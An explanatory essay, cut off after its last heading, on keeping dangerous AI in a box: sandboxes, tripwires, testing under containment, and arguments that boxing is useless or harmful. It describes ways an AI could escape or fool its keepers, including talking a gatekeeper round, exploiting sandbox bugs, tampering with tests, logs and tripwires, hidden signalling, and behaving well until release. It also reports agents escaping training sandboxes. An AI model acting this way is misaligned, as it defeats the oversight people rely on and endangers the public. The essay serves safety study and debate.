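# Should a dangerous AI be kept in a box? Containment, usefulness and release

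## What it means to keep an AI in a box

An AI box is any barrier that limits what an artificial intelligence can reach or affect, such as a locked room holding a computer with no network cable, or software that blocks an AI from most of the internet. People who worry about dangerous AI have been proposing boxes for more than thirty years, usually as part of a plan to build the AI, keep it where it can do no harm, find out whether it is safe, and only then decide whether to let it out. Many people who have thought hard about this plan believe it will fail, even though it sounds like common sense.

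In the classic, strict version of boxing, a powerful AI has no contact with the world except limited communication with a human liaison. Ruby and Multicore describe it this way in *AI Boxing (Containment)*, an encyclopedia entry on a forum for AI safety researchers. Other writers use "containment" or "confinement" and mostly mean the same thing. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, distinguish the two terms. They reserve "confinement" for restrictions that designers build into the AI's own hardware or software, and use "containment" for anything that stops an AI from gaining the upper hand over humanity, including other AIs that police it.

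### A medicine designer

Chemists might name a disease and have an AI propose drugs to treat it. To do this well, the AI needs a detailed understanding of how infections work, and it could use the same knowledge to design a pathogen.

An AI's developer might run it in a sandbox, the software form of a box, which is an isolated computing environment where the AI gets only certain files, tools and network connections. An escape happens when the AI finds a flaw in the sandbox and gets onto the internet without the developer's permission. Release, by contrast, is always a decision by people. The developer might give the AI wider access to the world, for example by connecting it to a robotic laboratory, or let outsiders use it, for example by selling subscriptions to hospitals. The developer can also hold back a finished AI, keeping it from the public while the company's own chemists or a few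 chosen partners use it.

A box can be more or less strict, and loosening it makes the AI more useful but less safe. If the developer seals the medicine designer up completely, so that nothing comes out, it is very safe but designs no medicines for anyone. If it can answer yes or no, chemists can ask whether a particular drug is likely to work. If it can write text, it can give them a whole recipe, which somebody then has to check. If it is connected to the robotic laboratory, the work goes much faster, but fewer people see what it is doing. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) call the balance between security and usability a crucial concern for any containment method, because the most secure one could leave the AI useless and defeat the purpose of building it.

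How much the medicine designer needs a box depends partly on how aligned and how capable it is. An AI is aligned if its goals and conduct are what its developers and users intend. Much of the writing on boxes concerns superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The medicine designer could be dangerous without being superintelligent, because it could be very bad at politics and conversation and still design a pathogen. A proof that no box could hold a superintelligence might therefore have very little bearing on whether a box could hold an AI that is expert in virology but weak at most other things.

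### Two barriers

The medicine designer could cause an epidemic in two ways. It might pursue goals that nobody intended by ordering genetic material online. Or it might have no such goals and give a pathogen to a person who asks for one.

A box limits what an AI can do by itself. Cutting its network connection, for example, stops it from ordering materials online. The box does much less to stop a person from misusing the AI, because its keepers have to leave a channel open for requests and answers if the AI is to be useful. Even if the box works perfectly, a user could ask for the design of a pathogen through that channel and carry the answer out of the building on a memory stick.

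Stopping that person requires barriers that keep people from using the AI, such as checks on customers, guards on the building, locks on the files that hold the model, and training that makes the AI refuse certain requests. These barriers do little to stop an AI with bad goals. Even if only a dozen vetted chemists may log in, an AI with a live connection to the supplier can place the order without them.

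Google DeepMind's researchers divide their plans the same way in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that matches people in every area.) Against misuse, they propose to identify dangerous capabilities early and keep hostile people away from them through security, access restrictions, monitoring and safeguards in the model itself. Against misalignment, they would first try to train a model with the right goals, then add monitoring and access control in case the training failed. Monitoring and access control are on both lists, which is probably one reason why people confuse the barriers. Against misuse, they help limit who may talk to the medicine designer, while against misalignment they help limit what the medicine designer may touch.

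An escape is a failure of the box, and a theft or leak is a failure of the barrier against people. Holding back restricts who may use an AI but not what the AI may do, so a held-back model can have unrestricted access to its developer's own computers. Publishing an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, gives up both barriers, because whoever downloads it can connect it to anything and nobody can recall the copies.

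Sometimes a step that reduces one danger increases another. The 2025 paper *Misalignment or misuse?* gives the example of corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets people correct it from outside. People who can correct a system can also repurpose it. The paper makes a similar argument about agency, the degree to which an AI pursues goals of its own. Less agency lowers the risk from misalignment but raises the risk from misuse. An AI that designs medicines and obeys anyone should give its keepers little trouble, but it would also obey a thief. One with firm purposes might refuse the thief, but it might not, and it might also refuse its keepers.

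### Limiting what an AI can do, or shaping what it wants

Boxing is one of several methods for controlling an AI that the philosopher Nick Bostrom catalogued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Later writers, including Alfonseca and colleagues, have reused his catalogue. Bostrom separates capability control, which limits what an AI can do, from motivation selection, which shapes its goals. A commentary on the book from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) describes the four kinds of capability control and Bostrom's doubts about each.

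| Method | What the keepers do | The trouble with it |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing | Restrict what goes in and out, with physical walls or with limits on information | A clever AI may talk a human gatekeeper round |
| Incentives | Arrange the AI's surroundings so that cooperating pays better than rebelling | The AI may not trust people to pay up |
| Stunting | Give it slow hardware, little memory or a narrow diet of data | Too much leaves dumb software, too little leaves the danger |
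| Tripwires | Run automatic checks that shut the AI down at signs of danger | A capable AI may get round them, and impatient developers may ignore them |

Incentives are the least obvious of these. In one version, the AI values only a series of secret number codes, which its keepers hand out one at a time and can destroy if it misbehaves. The first code is worth 99% of all the satisfaction the AI could ever have, the second is worth 99% of what is left, and so on. Because the next code is always worth nearly everything that remains, the AI would gain almost nothing from a long plot to seize the whole supply. If rebelling carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next code, and cooperating carries less than a 1% risk, the AI does better to cooperate. The scheme works only if the AI believes those percentages and its keepers can tell good behaviour from bad.

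Motivation selection tries to align the AI by shaping its goals. Developers could write ethical rules into the AI, or teach it to stay within modest bounds. They could give it a procedure for working out better moral rules than its makers have. They could also start from a mind that already has decent motives, such as a human one, and make it more intelligent. If one of these methods succeeded with the medicine designer, so that it wanted only to cure people and understood what that meant, a box would add little protection against the AI itself, but the barrier against thieves would matter as much as before.

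Barrett and Baum show how the two kinds of control fit together using a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to trace which failures must combine to cause an accident. In their tree, a superintelligence causes a catastrophe only if containment fails and the AI's goals are also unsafe, so either safeguard is enough to prevent one. I wouldn't rely too heavily on that, because the safeguards are unlikely to fail independently when an AI with unsafe goals is the kind that would try to escape.

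### From Good to Bostrom

Concern about controlling AI predates the idea of keeping it in a box. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that surpassed every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. Good favoured building the first such machine early, because he thought human survival depended on it. He wrote that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

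Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought Good had passed too quickly over what might go wrong. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge credits Eric Drexler, best known for writing on nanotechnology, with the idea of confining superhuman machines by rules or physical walls and examining their results before using them. Vinge rejects the idea as "intrinsically impractical." He compares the machine to a person locked in a house by keepers who think a million times more slowly. Over what the prisoner experiences as years, he argues, the prisoner would surely think of some helpful advice that would also lead to escape. He adds that rules strict enough to be safe would produce a weaker machine, and competition would favour the more dangerous kind. The locked-house story is an intuition and proves nothing by itself, but the argument about competition does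 not depend on superhuman cunning and remains persuasive.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, complained that designers of boxes worry about the hardware when the weak part is the person guarding it. He turned the dispute into a game, playing the AI in private text chats in March and July 2002 with a volunteer as gatekeeper. Both times he persuaded the gatekeeper to let him out, though he called the result strictly anecdotal.

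The philosopher David Chalmers was more hopeful in 2010. He suggested developing early AIs in simulated worlds and watching them there before giving them access to ours. In his 2014 book, Bostrom treats the box as an extra precaution, worth having because it is simple and seldom makes matters worse. He relies mainly on getting the AI's goals right. He also insists that people put some method of control in place before an AI becomes superintelligent, since afterwards it may be too late.

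### Where things stand, and what people disagree about

In December 2026, ordinary practice is far from the sealed room. Companies routinely give AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own using software tools, wide access to real systems. An agent may run programs, search the web and work in the same accounts as the staff. Many agents do run in sandboxes, but some of them got out in 2026. Leading laboratories also hold back models stronger than any they have released. This shouldn't reassure anyone worried about the AI itself, because a model the public can't use may still have plenty of access inside the company that made it.

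Arguments about containment tend to mix three questions: whether a box can hold the AI, whether holding it helps, and whether anyone should build such an AI in the first place. The first depends partly on computer security and partly on human weakness, and the answer may differ for a medicine designer and a superintelligence. The second depends on what happens during containment. Even a perfect box does little good if nobody learns anything from the AI inside it, or if a rival releases a similar one six months later, while a leaky box might still help a great deal if it gave people six months and they used the time to stock up on vaccines. Barrett and Baum's tree has a separate branch for the third question, since an AI that nobody creates cannot cause a catastrophe. Somebody can consistently think that building the medicine designer was a mistake and that, now it exists, it belongs in a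 box.

Four positions are common. Some people would keep a dangerous AI contained while they test it, and release it only when the evidence shows that it is safe. Others say containment is pointless, because the AI will escape or somebody will let it out, and the delay won't have made it less dangerous. A third group would keep the AI in its box permanently and use it as an oracle, an AI that affects the world only by answering questions. The fourth group expects people to release any AI this useful despite warnings, and would use the time before its release to prepare the world for it.

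## The case for containing an AI while it is tested

A box for testing a dangerous AI only has to hold long enough for people to learn whether the AI is safe, and to repair it if it isn't. Similarly, an isolation ward doesn't cure a fever, but it stops the patient from infecting other people during the few days the laboratory needs to run its tests.

The argument begins with how little developers know about a new AI. When they finish the medicine designer, they can't tell from its construction what it would do with a live connection to a supplier of genetic material. If they connected it to find out and had misjudged it, it might start an epidemic before they realised their mistake. In a sandbox with a fake supplier, the same misjudgement might lose them only an afternoon's work.

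Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, want containment to be a place to develop AIs with sturdier safety properties, such as corrigibility and value learning, in which the AI learns what humans value and acts on it. They say that containment "is not a long-term solution for AI safety." Experience with software suggests that developers are very unlikely to get these safety properties right on the first try, so containment is needed for the attempts that fail.

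### Chalmers's leakproof world

In a 2010 paper about AIs designing better AIs until they far surpass us, David Chalmers sets out the plan in steps, the first of which is to build the AI in a simulated world inside a computer. An AI with a robot body would compete with people for space and energy and could hurt them directly, whereas an AI in a simulation could act freely on its own surroundings without affecting ours.

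Next, the designers make sure that nothing leaks out by writing the laws of the simulated world so that no action inside it leads to an exit. One of Chalmers's maxims is "No red pills", a reference to the pill people swallow to leave a simulation in the film *The Matrix*. People outside can then put the AI in many different environments and examine both its behaviour and its processing. The AIs might even build generations of cleverer successors inside the simulation while the people outside judge whether they are benign. Chalmers called this ideal the leakproof singularity.

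But he then argues that a truly leakproof box is "impossible, or at least pointless", because an AI that has no effect on us is of no use or interest to us. Somebody has to observe the AI, which lets information out, and those observers can also release it. An AI that could talk to them might describe the diseases it would cure and the people who will die in the coming days if it stays inside. If it couldn't talk but had read human books, it could work out what behaviour would persuade them to let it out.

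So information mustn't leak in either. The designers would have to tell the AI nothing about humanity and remove any quirk in its world that hinted at a maker. Chalmers doubts that they would catch every hint. He concludes that a superintelligence that wants to get out almost certainly will.

He still recommends the box, because the first AIs to need one won't be superintelligences. If an AI is at human level or somewhat above it, he thinks people can reasonably expect to watch it for at least an initial period without handing over control. The method isn't foolproof, but he thinks it is almost certainly safer than starting with robots.

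An AI in a simulated world can run no faster than the underlying computer allows, and simulating a whole physical world, brains included, would take enormous computing power. A less demanding design gives the world simple physics and runs the AIs' minds separately. If an AI in that world examined its own body, it would find no brain and might well conclude that minds are separate from matter. It would also have trouble rewriting itself. Chalmers doesn't much mind these limits, since they let people study early AIs without worrying about runaway self-improvement.

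If an AI turns out badly, the observers can leave it in isolation. Chalmers is reluctant to switch it off, because he thinks that would be a form of genocide if the AIs are conscious, but he sees nothing wrong with slowing the clock while people work on other systems. If an AI turns out well, the observers widen its access in stages, starting with limited communication and later adding a body in our world and access to its own code.

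Vinge's story describes a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers. Controlling the clock is a partial answer, because the people testing an AI own the computer and can run the AI at a speed they can keep up with, though they would get less work out of it.

Developers have since dropped half of this approach. The leading models learn from an enormous quantity of human writing, so they contain information about us before the first test. The other half, observing an AI before widening its access, still applies. But it only helps if AIs spend some time at a level where people can still contain them. If an AI went from human level to superintelligence in a week, people would have only that week to observe it.

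### Protecting the test as well as the world

A box is also meant to keep test results accurate. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) gives the example of an AI that learns to play Super Mario Brothers and whose only goal is a high score. Human players have already found bugs that let them run their own code inside the game and set the score to the largest number that fits in its four-byte field, 2³¹ − 1, or about 2.1 billion. A capable AI might do the same, then notice that the program around the game can register larger numbers and look for another bug that lets it run code on the host machine.

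By this point the AI has broken out of two computing environments, and its score has jumped enormously each time. It isn't trying to harm anyone, but it is now loose on a server, where it might discover the internet and other Mario games whose scores it could raise. The score the researchers see doesn't measure how well it plays.

Babcock and colleagues expect the same trouble in tests of safety. An AI that knows about a test will probably want to pass it, even if it lacks the property that the test is meant to detect. Disconnecting the computer from the internet doesn't solve this. As Babcock and colleagues point out in their 2017 guidelines, a disconnected AI could still tamper with the test, the monitoring system or the hardware. They therefore ask for more than a sealed room:

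| What the box should provide | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| No unintended channels | The AI signals through radio interference, or reads deleted files from a disk |
| Trustworthy logs | A programmer inspects the AI and sees what it chose to show |
| Reliable checks | The AI removes the tripwire that should shut it down |
| Reproducibility | Strange behaviour appears once, and nobody can make it happen again |
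| Secure reset | The AI alters the machine's built-in software and affects the next test |
| Isolation between tests | Two experiments on the same hardware pass messages to each other |

No software available in 2016 met all these requirements, though Babcock and colleagues thought that someone could build it, mostly from existing parts.

Babcock and colleagues also sort boxes by how much they burden the developer. A light measure, such as an off-switch within easy reach, takes about as much effort as adding a software library. A medium one noticeably slows the work. A heavy one severely hinders it, for example by letting the AI answer only a few multiple-choice questions. Earlier writers concentrated on heavy boxes, but Babcock and colleagues argue that developers in a competitive field won't use them. Light boxes could well prevent more harm if every laboratory used them and nobody installed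 the heavy ones. An inconvenient box can even be dangerous, because a researcher with a deadline may disable something important to get round it. Still, they doubt that light measures would be enough for an AI that had shown it could improve itself.

To make an affordable box stronger, they would nest several different barriers around the AI and add alarms. The AI has to break the inner barrier before it can start on the next one. If the alarm works, the developers can shut the AI down while the outer barriers still stand. So a box can have flaws and still contain the AI, provided that the AI doesn't find a way through every barrier before anyone notices the first breach.

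### What to do with the time

While the box holds, the most obvious step is to test the AI in varied settings. The medicine designer's keepers could give it the same task a hundred times and change one detail each time. In some runs the supplier's ordering page is open. In others the supervisor seems to have gone home, or the fastest route to a cure involves a dangerous virus. The keepers would learn something important if the AI behaved well only when a supervisor seemed to be there.

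Unlike a human prisoner, an AI can be copied, reset to an earlier state and run again with no memory of the last attempt. If the box makes runs reproducible, testers can replay a suspicious episode exactly, with extra monitoring, and find the step where it went wrong.

They can also inspect the AI's internals. An AI model is a huge collection of numbers, all of which its developer can read, but working out what they mean is much harder. Researchers look for internal patterns that go with particular ideas or habits, then strengthen or weaken a pattern and see whether the AI's behaviour changes. If the medicine-designing AI calls a compound harmless while one of its internal patterns linked to toxicity is active, its keepers have a reason to check the compound before anyone takes it. This evidence matters most when an AI might be faking good behaviour.

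The developer can also retrain an AI that has failed and test it again. The second round needs tests that were not used in the retraining, because otherwise the AI may have learned to pass those particular tests and little else. This takes patience, since each new failure uses up another set of tests.

Finally, people outside the laboratory can prepare. If the keepers find that the medicine designer can design a certain kind of pathogen, governments can stock vaccines against it, and suppliers can start screening orders for the pathogen's parts. The medicine designer could help design the vaccines. These preparations are useful even if testing never establishes whether the AI is safe, and they help against a similar AI built by somebody else.

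### Superintelligences that check one another

Chalmers's plan relies on human observers, who may be poor judges of something much cleverer than they are. Negozio (2025), in *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol*, proposes that superintelligences judge one another instead. Several very different ones are kept in separate boxes and can't talk to humans or directly to each other. Each can rewrite itself to become aligned if the others approve the change. It can then submit a proof that it has succeeded, to which outside monitors attach a record of its hardware and software. The others judge the proof without seeing one another's verdicts.

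A superintelligence earns reputation by judging correctly and loses it by judging wrongly. It gets out only if its own reputation is high and several others with high reputations accept its proof. Any superintelligence that the others catch hiding messages in its submissions is terminated immediately.

But somebody has to decide which judgements are correct. Negozio looks for the largest group of superintelligences that keep agreeing with one another, and treats the majority view in that group as the truth. A professor could use a similar method on students who blame a flat tyre for missing an exam, by asking each one separately which tyre it was. Students who are telling the truth will agree, while liars who didn't plan for the question probably won't.

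Suppose two honest superintelligences each misjudge one item in ten, at random. They agree 82% of the time, because both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time. If their error rates are *a* and *b*, they agree with probability 1 − *a* − *b* + 2*ab*, which is more than a half whenever both rates are below a half. Negozio assumes that any pair with a dishonest member agrees on each item with probability one half. Given enough items, 82% and 50% are easy to tell apart. With ten superintelligences and 500 items, his formula gives a chance of under half a percent that at least one pair's measured agreement differs from its expected value by ten percentage points or more.

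The algebra is fine, but the result depends almost entirely on the coin-toss assumption, which looks wrong. Negozio defends it by saying that there are infinitely many false definitions of alignment and only one true one, so liars who can't communicate won't settle on the same falsehood. But a verdict on a proof has only two possible values. Superintelligences that all want to get out could each decide, without communicating, to accept every proof, and they would then always agree. If they outnumbered the honest ones, the method would identify them as the truth-tellers. A superintelligence that judged honestly for years and lied only about the proof that mattered would also violate the assumption.

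Negozio admits to several other limits. He doesn't explain how to make superintelligences that differ enough from one another, or how to build boxes that can hold them. Running so many would take a lot of computing power. More boxes also mean more chances of an escape. If each of ten boxes had a 5% chance of failing, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one failed would be about 40%. Building ten boxes that reliably hold superintelligences would require solving the problem Chalmers thought hopeless.

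### Proof of safeguards before each step

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, demand proof earlier, before anyone builds the more capable AI. In *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November 2026, they propose that laboratories agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before going beyond each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. Altman and Brockman think even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding, so good test results on alignment wouldn't be enough for them.

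Such a limit follows the same reasoning as Chalmers's stages, in that people learn to handle one level before they allow the next. It also avoids his worst problem, because nobody would have to contain a superintelligence they couldn't yet monitor. But it isn't a box, since a laboratory could stay below the limit and still give its AI access to everything.

Altman and Brockman propose that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but they don't say where it should be set, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The commentator Stephen Downes read the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits (Downes, 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*). His reading is harsh, but a limit with no set level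 and nobody to check compliance doesn't yet restrain anyone.

OpenAI suggests using perplexity as a yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as someone choosing among eight equally likely options. A lower perplexity is better. Developers usually track its logarithm, which they call pretraining loss because they measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a mass of text. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that pretraining loss has held up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

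Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he publishes Anthropic's loss curve and offers to work on shared measures, but argues that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A Chinese technology news article, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), gives his figures.

Kaplan's first objection is that loss doesn't reflect anything a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, where it earns rewards for solving problems or writing working code. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also thinks that laboratories could cheat with almost no effort, by changing the training to make the loss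 look worse without making the model less capable.

The remaining drawback, and the most serious for alignment, is that a limit on pretraining alone would lead laboratories to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce AIs that depart from what people intend. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. The limit might therefore give people more time to study AIs but make those AIs less trustworthy.

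Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that perplexity scores are hard to compare across laboratories because they split text into pieces differently and use different data. He still finds the measure useful for following one laboratory's models over time.

Kaplan would keep tracking loss, along with the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring matters most for containment. A model can become much better at chemistry without weakening its box, but if it becomes good at hiding what it does, the people containing it can no longer rely on their tests.

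### What the case needs

The plan works only if the box holds until the tests and repairs are finished. This is much easier than holding forever, which is why both Chalmers and Babcock et al. can be pessimistic about containing a superintelligence and still want boxes for earlier AIs. If the box fails early in testing, the world is roughly where it would have been without one.

The tests must also be ones that a dangerous AI is more likely to fail than a safe one. Suppose the keepers think there is a 20% chance that the medicine designer is dangerous. If a safe AI passes their tests 95% of the time and a dangerous one passes 30% of the time, a pass lowers that chance to about 7%. But if a dangerous AI can behave well until its release, a manoeuvre known as the treacherous turn, it may also pass 95% of the time, and the chance stays at 20%. If the keepers then took the pass as a reason to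 connect the AI to the robotic laboratory, they would be worse off than if they had run no tests.

People also have to act on bad results, and there is some evidence that they will. Constantin reports that OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a training sandbox. Pausing is difficult because it puts a developer at a disadvantage, which is why OpenAI wants rules that bind every laboratory. A developer that contains an AI that fails its tests has to watch rivals release theirs. If the AI designs medicines, the developer also has to explain the delay to people who are ill.

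## The case that containment is pointless

People who think containment is pointless have different reasons. Some say that an AI able to do useful work from inside a box can also do harm from there. Others say that every box eventually fails, so containment only delays the disaster. A few philosophers argue that safety measures, including boxes, make the eventual disaster worse. These arguments rest on different premises, so any one of them could be right even if the others are wrong.

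### Safe but useless

An AI's keepers could easily stop it from affecting the world by burying its computers in a dozen metres of concrete and never letting anyone near them. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a book together about the dangers of superintelligence, use this example in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It. The buried AI would be safe, but it couldn't cure cancer or invent anything for anyone. Chalmers called a leakproof box pointless for much the same reason.

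Most proposals for boxes therefore leave an opening, and Yudkowsky and Soares think the opening ruins the box. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A contained AI is worth having only if it changes something in the world outside.
2. Any channel through which it can change things for the better can also carry harm.
3. The keepers can't filter out the harm, because they want the AI for work that no human can do or properly check.
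4. So the keepers lose the safety of the box as soon as they get what they wanted from the AI.

To illustrate this, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that may talk to only one person, Alice. Suppose the medicine designer has become a superintelligence and gives Alice a 300-step recipe for a microbe that destroys tumours. She orders the ingredients, sets the temperatures and grows the culture. She can confirm that she followed every step, but neither she nor anyone else in the building knows why step 140 calls for one enzyme rather than another. If the microbe also does something terrible five years later, Alice will have made it herself. Yudkowsky and Soares write that by letting the AI talk to Alice, its keepers have in effect given it arms and legs.

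Alice could refuse every request to let the AI out and still build the microbe, because her job is to build what the AI designs. Readers often take the story to be about the AI persuading her to release it. Yudkowsky and Soares think a clever enough AI probably could, but their argument doesn't depend on it. They compare checking such a design to working out what a machine does when it was built by advanced aliens with a strong incentive to trick you.

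The weakest step is the claim that the keepers can't filter out the harm. Checking is often much easier than inventing, and people can check some things without understanding them. Doctors gave patients aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. Alice's employers could try the microbe on mice, then on a few volunteers, and wait. Such trials would be better at catching the AI's mistakes than deliberate sabotage, because they would miss a harm it had timed to appear after they ended. Computers can check some other kinds of answer, such as mathematical proofs.

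Containment also comes in degrees, and the keepers can tighten it by asking the AI for less. If chemists ask which of ten approved drugs to try first on a new disease, the most harmful thing the AI can do is recommend the worst of the ten. But the chemists also get less help, since all ten drugs may be useless against the disease.

### A tighter box that allowed more work

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) suggests that tightening a box does not always make the AI inside it less useful, so Yudkowsky and Soares may not be right about every kind of AI. Its figures come from one ordinary product, Claude Code, which is Anthropic's programming agent and runs on the user's own computer. When it launched, Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask permission before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved roughly 93% of these requests,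 and they paid less attention to each one as they saw more of them.

Anthropic then put Claude Code in a sandbox, where it can read files and write to its working folder but has no network access unless the user grants it. Because the sandbox rules out many dangerous actions, the agent can do most of its work without asking permission. The sandbox cut permission requests by 84% and let the agent do more work unattended.

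These figures measure interruptions, not accidents. A 93% approval rate could mean that users were careless, as Anthropic believes, or that nearly all the requests were harmless. But the figures show that a developer can sometimes improve both safety and usefulness, at least when it replaces approval by a tired user.

That gain is limited, because once a developer has replaced the inefficient safeguards, it has to choose between safety and usefulness again. Anthropic's most confined way of running code, for example, is a temporary container on its own servers, which has no access to the user's files and keeps no workspace between sessions. Very little can go wrong there, but it is also where the agent can do the least.

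The result may not carry over to a superintelligence. Claude Code's sandbox protects a computer while the agent writes a program, but it doesn't protect anyone once the user takes the program out of the sandbox and runs it. Programmers can accept that risk because they can read the code, test it, and restore a backup if it goes wrong. Alice can't check the recipe by reading it, and she can't restore the population from a backup if the recipe harms people. A superintelligence might also find a hole in a sandbox that has held against ordinary software and human hackers.

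So the dilemma is serious for a superintelligence that people use for inventions nobody understands, and much less serious for a weaker AI that answers modest questions. But Yudkowsky and Soares think the weaker AI's keepers won't stick to modest questions, because an AI that reads your email and browses the web earns more money than one that doesn't. They also expect that if one company kept its AI tightly confined, a more reckless company's AI would end up controlling the future.

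They correctly predicted that companies would loosen their boxes. In May 2026, Anthropic's engineers wrote that a year earlier they would have rejected out of hand giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service. By the time they wrote, such access was routine. This loosening is a reason to make boxes compulsory, or perhaps to lose faith in the industry, but it doesn't show that a box would fail if a company used one.

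### Only a matter of time

The postponement argument grants that a contained AI may be useful for a while. It is short, and it sounds hard to escape:

1. The AI would cause a catastrophe if it were free.
2. No box lasts for ever.
3. So the AI will get free one day and cause the catastrophe, and boxing it only changes the date.

The opening premise describes what would happen if the AI got out now, but the conclusion is about the day the box fails, which may be years away. The conclusion follows only if the AI will be just as dangerous on that day and the world just as vulnerable. People build sandbag walls even though they won't hold back a river for ever, because the water may go down or the families behind the wall may have time to leave.

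Retraining the medicine designer or stockpiling vaccines might eventually remove the danger. Its keepers could also delete it, in which case the box would only need to hold until then.

Suppose the box fails at a constant rate of λ per year, and people find a remedy (anything that makes the escape harmless or impossible) at a constant rate of μ per year. If the two are independent, the chance that the remedy comes first is μ/(λ + μ). If λ = 0.1, the box lasts ten years on average and is certain to fail eventually if the AI stays in it. If μ = 0.2, a remedy takes five years on average, and the chance that it comes first is two in three. Halving the box's failure rate raises that chance to 80%.

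The postponement argument describes the special case in which μ, the rate at which people find a remedy, is zero. The chance of a remedy is then zero however strong the box is. If the AI is studying its box, the model is too optimistic, because λ, the rate of escape, would rise with time. That would give people less time, but it wouldn't affect whether they can use the time they have.

Even if no remedy ever came, postponing a catastrophe for ten years would give everyone alive ten more years. Doctors can only postpone death too, yet nobody thinks that makes medicine pointless. Anyone who concludes that the box is worthless must think that those years are also worthless, or that the drawbacks of containment outweigh them.

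A better version of the argument is that containment makes things worse. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred describe how this could happen if deploying AI were banned but research were not. Investors would wait and keep funding more powerful models. The temptation to use these models would grow until the ban collapsed, and then they would all be deployed at once. Sterri and Skjelbred think this would arguably be more dangerous than deploying and testing models gradually in the real world, and that the sudden jump in unemployment could cause extreme social unrest.

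A developer could make the same mistake with a box by using it to build ever stronger AIs that the outside world has no experience of. The danger is smaller if the developer contains one finished AI and widens its access in steps. What the keepers learn also matters, because an AI planning a treacherous turn might behave perfectly for ten years and teach them nothing, in which case μ really would be close to zero.

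### The climber and the chalk

*AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2025) turns the worry that delay makes things worse into a general argument against safety measures. The argument starts with a rock climber who we are certain will fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher, but it won't stop her from falling. If she falls now, she will break a few bones, and if she falls from much higher up, she will die. So we shouldn't give her the chalk.

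They think AI safety measures may be like the chalk. Their argument has three premises about the facts:

| Premise | The climber | The AI |
|---|---|---|
| Certain failure | She will fall | A safety failure will happen |
| Getting worse | The higher we expect her to be when she first falls, the worse we should expect the result to be | The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be |
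| Comparison | With chalk, we should expect her first fall to be from higher up | With safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails |

The argument also relies on a moral premise, called common decency, that you shouldn't do something you expect to make things worse. It follows that we shouldn't supply the safety measures. For AI, a failure means an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths. The argument uses expected severity, so it allows for luck. Some falls could land on pillows and others on spikes, as long as higher falls are worse on average.

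With a box, the story might go like this. A sandbox stops today's medicine-designing AI from escaping and killing 20,000 people. Because nothing has gone wrong, the company builds three more generations, and the sandbox fails to contain the last one, which kills 20 million. Without the sandbox, the first disaster would have been a thousand times smaller.

Cappelen and colleagues object to safety measures that let a dangerous thing go on growing, not to safety in general. For example, sterilising surgical instruments doesn't produce more dangerous instruments, and locking your front door doesn't produce more powerful burglars.

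### Can safety outrun the danger?

Cappelen and colleagues sort the possible replies into optimism, mitigation and holism. An optimist denies that failure is certain, and so has to believe that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Safety work that only makes accidents rarer isn't enough, because a rarer accident comes later, when AI is more powerful.

They doubt it partly because every safety measure depends at some point on programmers, regulators or off-switches, none of which can be perfectly reliable. Near-perfect safety also takes very fine control, while a powerful AI can do enormous damage without any such precision. Using powerful AI to improve the safety measures might let safety keep pace with danger on average, but a single lapse would be enough for disaster, and the later it came, the more powerful the AI would be.

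Cappelen and colleagues still accept too readily that failure is certain. If the chance of a failure is 1% every year, the total chance is about 63% over a century and approaches certainty after that. But if the chance starts at 1% and halves every year, the total never reaches 2%, however long people wait. So failure isn't inevitable just because there is some risk every year. They would answer that nobody can keep halving the risk from an AI that grows more powerful without limit. That may well be true, but people could also stop making it more powerful.

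### Handles on the rock

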